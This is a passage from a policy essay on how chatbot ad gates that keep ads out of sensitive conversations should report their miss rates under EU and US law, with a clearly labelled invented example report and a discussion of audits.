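On this reading, a question about refunding an unopened pram could be health data if the rest of the chat suggests a miscarriage, even if the classifier misses it. The gate's score could also be health data. A company therefore probably needs an Article 9 exception even if it reads a chat only to withhold an ad. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* reports that OpenAI will ask Europeans for permission to personalise ads. Their consent would help under the GDPR, but not under Article 26(3) if the ban applies.

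### Broken promises in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of Article 15. Its main tool is the ban on deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and the FTC does not have to prove intent.

The FTC has used this power against broken privacy promises and inflated accuracy claims. In 2023 the therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million over charges that it had shared health data for advertising after promising not to. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, though it was only 53% accurate in a test on general text.

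OpenAI's wording could therefore matter. On its help page, the company answered "No" to whether ads appear in sensitive chats, and a reasonable person might take that to mean never, or almost never. The European help text quoted by PPC Land is worded more carefully. It describes ads as "not eligible to appear" near such topics, which states the rule rather than how often the system follows it, so it would still be true if the gate missed one sensitive chat in ten.

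This gives a company a reason not to measure its misses, since a published miss rate of 10% could be evidence against a flat "No". It is safer to change the promise and publish the rate together, because users who know that the gate sometimes fails are harder to mislead.

Before the ads launched, US Senator Markey (2026) wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies, though one senator's letter can't compel an answer. He asked how OpenAI would keep ads out of sensitive conversations, whether it would use those conversations for advertising, and whether it had tested its recommendations for manipulation and privacy violations. He didn't ask how often the gate fails, so OpenAI could have answered every question without giving a number.

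The FTC can subpoena companies for this information. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that it sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Those categories are broad enough to include the error rate of a classifier that switches ads on and off, but ad placement was not among the reported subjects.

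### What existing reports hide

Social media companies have published error figures for years, so a chatbot company would not have to start from nothing.

Companies often report prevalence, which measures how much harmful content users still see. YouTube estimated that in late 2020, 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views were of videos that broke its rules. Prevalence describes the average user's experience well but doesn't show recall, the share of rule-breaking items that a filter removes. If 20 of every 10,000 items break the rules and a filter removes 4, 16 remain and recall is 20%. If 200 break the rules and a filter removes 184, 16 still remain, but recall is 92%. Neither prevalence nor recall counts the harmless items that a filter removes.

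DSA reports contain accuracy, precision and recall. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from the first reports to use a standard EU template, covering the second half of 2025. The three figures can be checked against each other. If they describe the same sample, the share of it that broke the rules must be:

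share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The last column applies this formula to the figures the platforms reported.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | Roughly 75% |
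| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

A filter that never removed anything would have matched YouTube's high accuracy. YouTube's very low recall may come from an unusual definition rather than a broken filter, but readers can't tell which. Facebook misses nearly half of the content it looks for, yet its accuracy rounds to 100%.

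TikTok probably measured its much higher recall on posts that were already under suspicion, because its figures imply that 96% of the posts in the sample broke the rules, which can't be true of TikTok as a whole. A test like that leaves out the misses nobody suspected, which matter most for a feature gate. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same sample, because its precision and recall would give an accuracy of at least 88%.

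The language figures are patchier. Of the eight platforms, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, and three others reported by country instead of by language. A template doesn't make numbers comparable unless it also specifies how to draw the sample.

AI companies more often publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, training and test results. OpenAI's card for its Privacy Filter usefully gives recall by language. However, a model card describes a classifier before anyone builds it into a product. The card would stay the same even though the model could miss twice as many disclosures in a product with a higher threshold or no hold rule.

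### A one-page report for a gate

A useful report would describe how the whole gate performed on live conversations. The example below is for an imaginary chatbot's ad gate, and **every number in it is invented**. The overall rates match those in the earlier example of a million conversations.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gate and version | Ad gate 4.2, January to June |
| What counts as sensitive | Serious illness, bereavement, acute distress or serious financial hardship affecting the user or someone close to them, stated or implied |
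| What counts as caught | The gate blocked ads on at least one sensitive turn |
| Prevalence | 5.0% of chats (4.6% to 5.4%) |
| Recall | 90% (87% to 93%) |
| False alarm rate | 2.0% of ordinary chats (1.7% to 2.4%) |
| Detection delay, caught chats | None in 88%, one or two turns in 9%, longer in 3% |
| Human reading | 300 marked and 2,000 unmarked chats, chosen at random |
| Rater agreement | 96% of chats, κ = 0.78, with 10% labelled sensitive |
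| If the classifier fails | No ad |
| Changes | Threshold lowered in March. On this period's chats, version 4.1 would have had 86% recall and a 1.4% false alarm rate |

A second table breaks down the errors:

| Group | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% (89% to 96%) | 1.5% |
| French, German and Spanish | 90% (83% to 95%) | 2.0% |
| All other languages | 78% (66% to 87%) | 4.0% |
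| 1 to 5 turns | 94% (90% to 97%) | 1.2% |
| 6 to 20 turns | 89% (83% to 94%) | 2.5% |
| More than 20 turns | 79% (67% to 88%) | 7.6% |

The definition comes first because it is the easiest part to change unnoticed. A company could raise its recall by dropping a hard-to-detect topic, such as financial hardship, from its list of topics. OpenAI revised its ad policy seven times in 2026, so comparing two reports would mean little unless the company also gave the new results under the old definition.

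If a company reported only that recall rose from 86% in one report to 90% in the next, readers couldn't tell whether the gate had improved or users had started stating their troubles more plainly. Running the old version on the new chats separates these explanations, because both versions are then tested on the same chats.

Readers can act on this breakdown. Someone who discusses a parent's illness over 40 turns, for example, would learn that the gate misses about one in five chats of that length. The wide interval for less common languages also shows where the company should pay people to read more chats.

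For a model gate, companies should also report how many users the gate switched by mistake and for how long. For memory, they should report how many sensitive facts the chatbot stored without being asked, since each can affect many later chats.

### Objections to publishing

**Gaming.** Publishing a gate's weak points could help people exploit them. This is a serious objection for a weapons classifier, because an attacker who saw that recall was low in one language would know to use that language. Few people want to fool an ad gate, though an advertiser might try to reach the long chats it handles badly. A company could publish results for broad groups, as in the example, and give regulators the detail. For gates that guard against weapons or cyberattacks, it might be better to share even the overall recall only with regulators and auditors.

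**Privacy.** Somebody has to read private chats to find the misses, and a legal duty to report would not automatically permit that. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's (2025) summary of the data protection board's draft guidance, any processing under the DSA still needs a valid basis in the GDPR and must use as little data as possible. The example needs 2,300 chats out of a million, and the company could limit that sample to users who have agreed to such checks. The results would then describe other users less well, but they would be far better than no estimate.

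If two people each spent five minutes on every one of the 2,300 chats, it would take about 380 hours and cost $23,000 at $60 an hour. Repeating this separately in 20 languages would cost $460,000, or about 0.05% of the $1 billion a year that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in by August 2026. Cost is a better objection for small companies, and the DSA exempts most of them from Article 15. It is also a good objection for very rare categories, where a precise figure could require hundreds of thousands of chats.

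Reporting a classifier's recall wouldn't expose trade secrets, because a figure such as 90% doesn't reveal how the classifier works. Microsoft has already published far more about the design of Copilot's gate. Companies have more reason to worry that reporting will make them look worse than rivals that stay silent. If one company reports a 10% miss rate and its rival reports nothing, journalists will write about the first. This is a good argument for making every large company report on the same terms.

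### Who should check the figures?

A company that sells ads has a financial interest in how strict its gate is. In the first section's example, if every conversation were equally likely to carry an ad, a company that chose the lower threshold over the middle one would lose about twelve ads for each misplaced one it prevented. It can easily measure the lost income, but most of the harm it prevents is hard to measure.

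That doesn't mean companies cheat. They also lose money if users stop trusting them, and Microsoft trained Copilot's gate to treat a misplaced ad as twice as bad as a missed sale. But someone has to decide whether a neighbour's cancer counts, which chats to sample and whose label to use when raters disagree. Each decision can be reasonable, but a company paid per ad has a reason to make them all in its own favour. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues for regular independent audits of AI advertising and for separating the teams that optimise ads from those that align the model.

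ChatGPT will now have an independent audit every year under the DSA, but the early audits of social media were not very thorough. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, including how auditors checked the ban on ads based on sensitive data. YouTube's auditors confirmed that advertisers couldn't select sensitive categories, Meta's noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data, and TikTok's tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords. None of these checks could show whether the ad system used permitted signals to reach the same people that sensitive data would have identified.

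Solarova and colleagues also found that platforms fared worse when their auditors admitted uncertainty. TikTok's auditors reached negative conclusions where they acknowledged that they lacked evidence. YouTube's auditors wrote that the platform separated minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", gave no figures, and reached a positive conclusion. Platforms also choose and pay their auditors, who may hesitate to upset a client.

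An audit of a feature gate should therefore produce numbers. The auditor, not the company, should draw the random sample, hire the people who label it, and publish the result even if the confidence interval is wide. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and recording how the system responds, which for an ad gate would mean matched chats like the suitcase questions described earlier. Each method provides a check on the other. A company could tune its gate to pass a known set of test chats, but tuning it to pass a random sample of real ones would be much harder.
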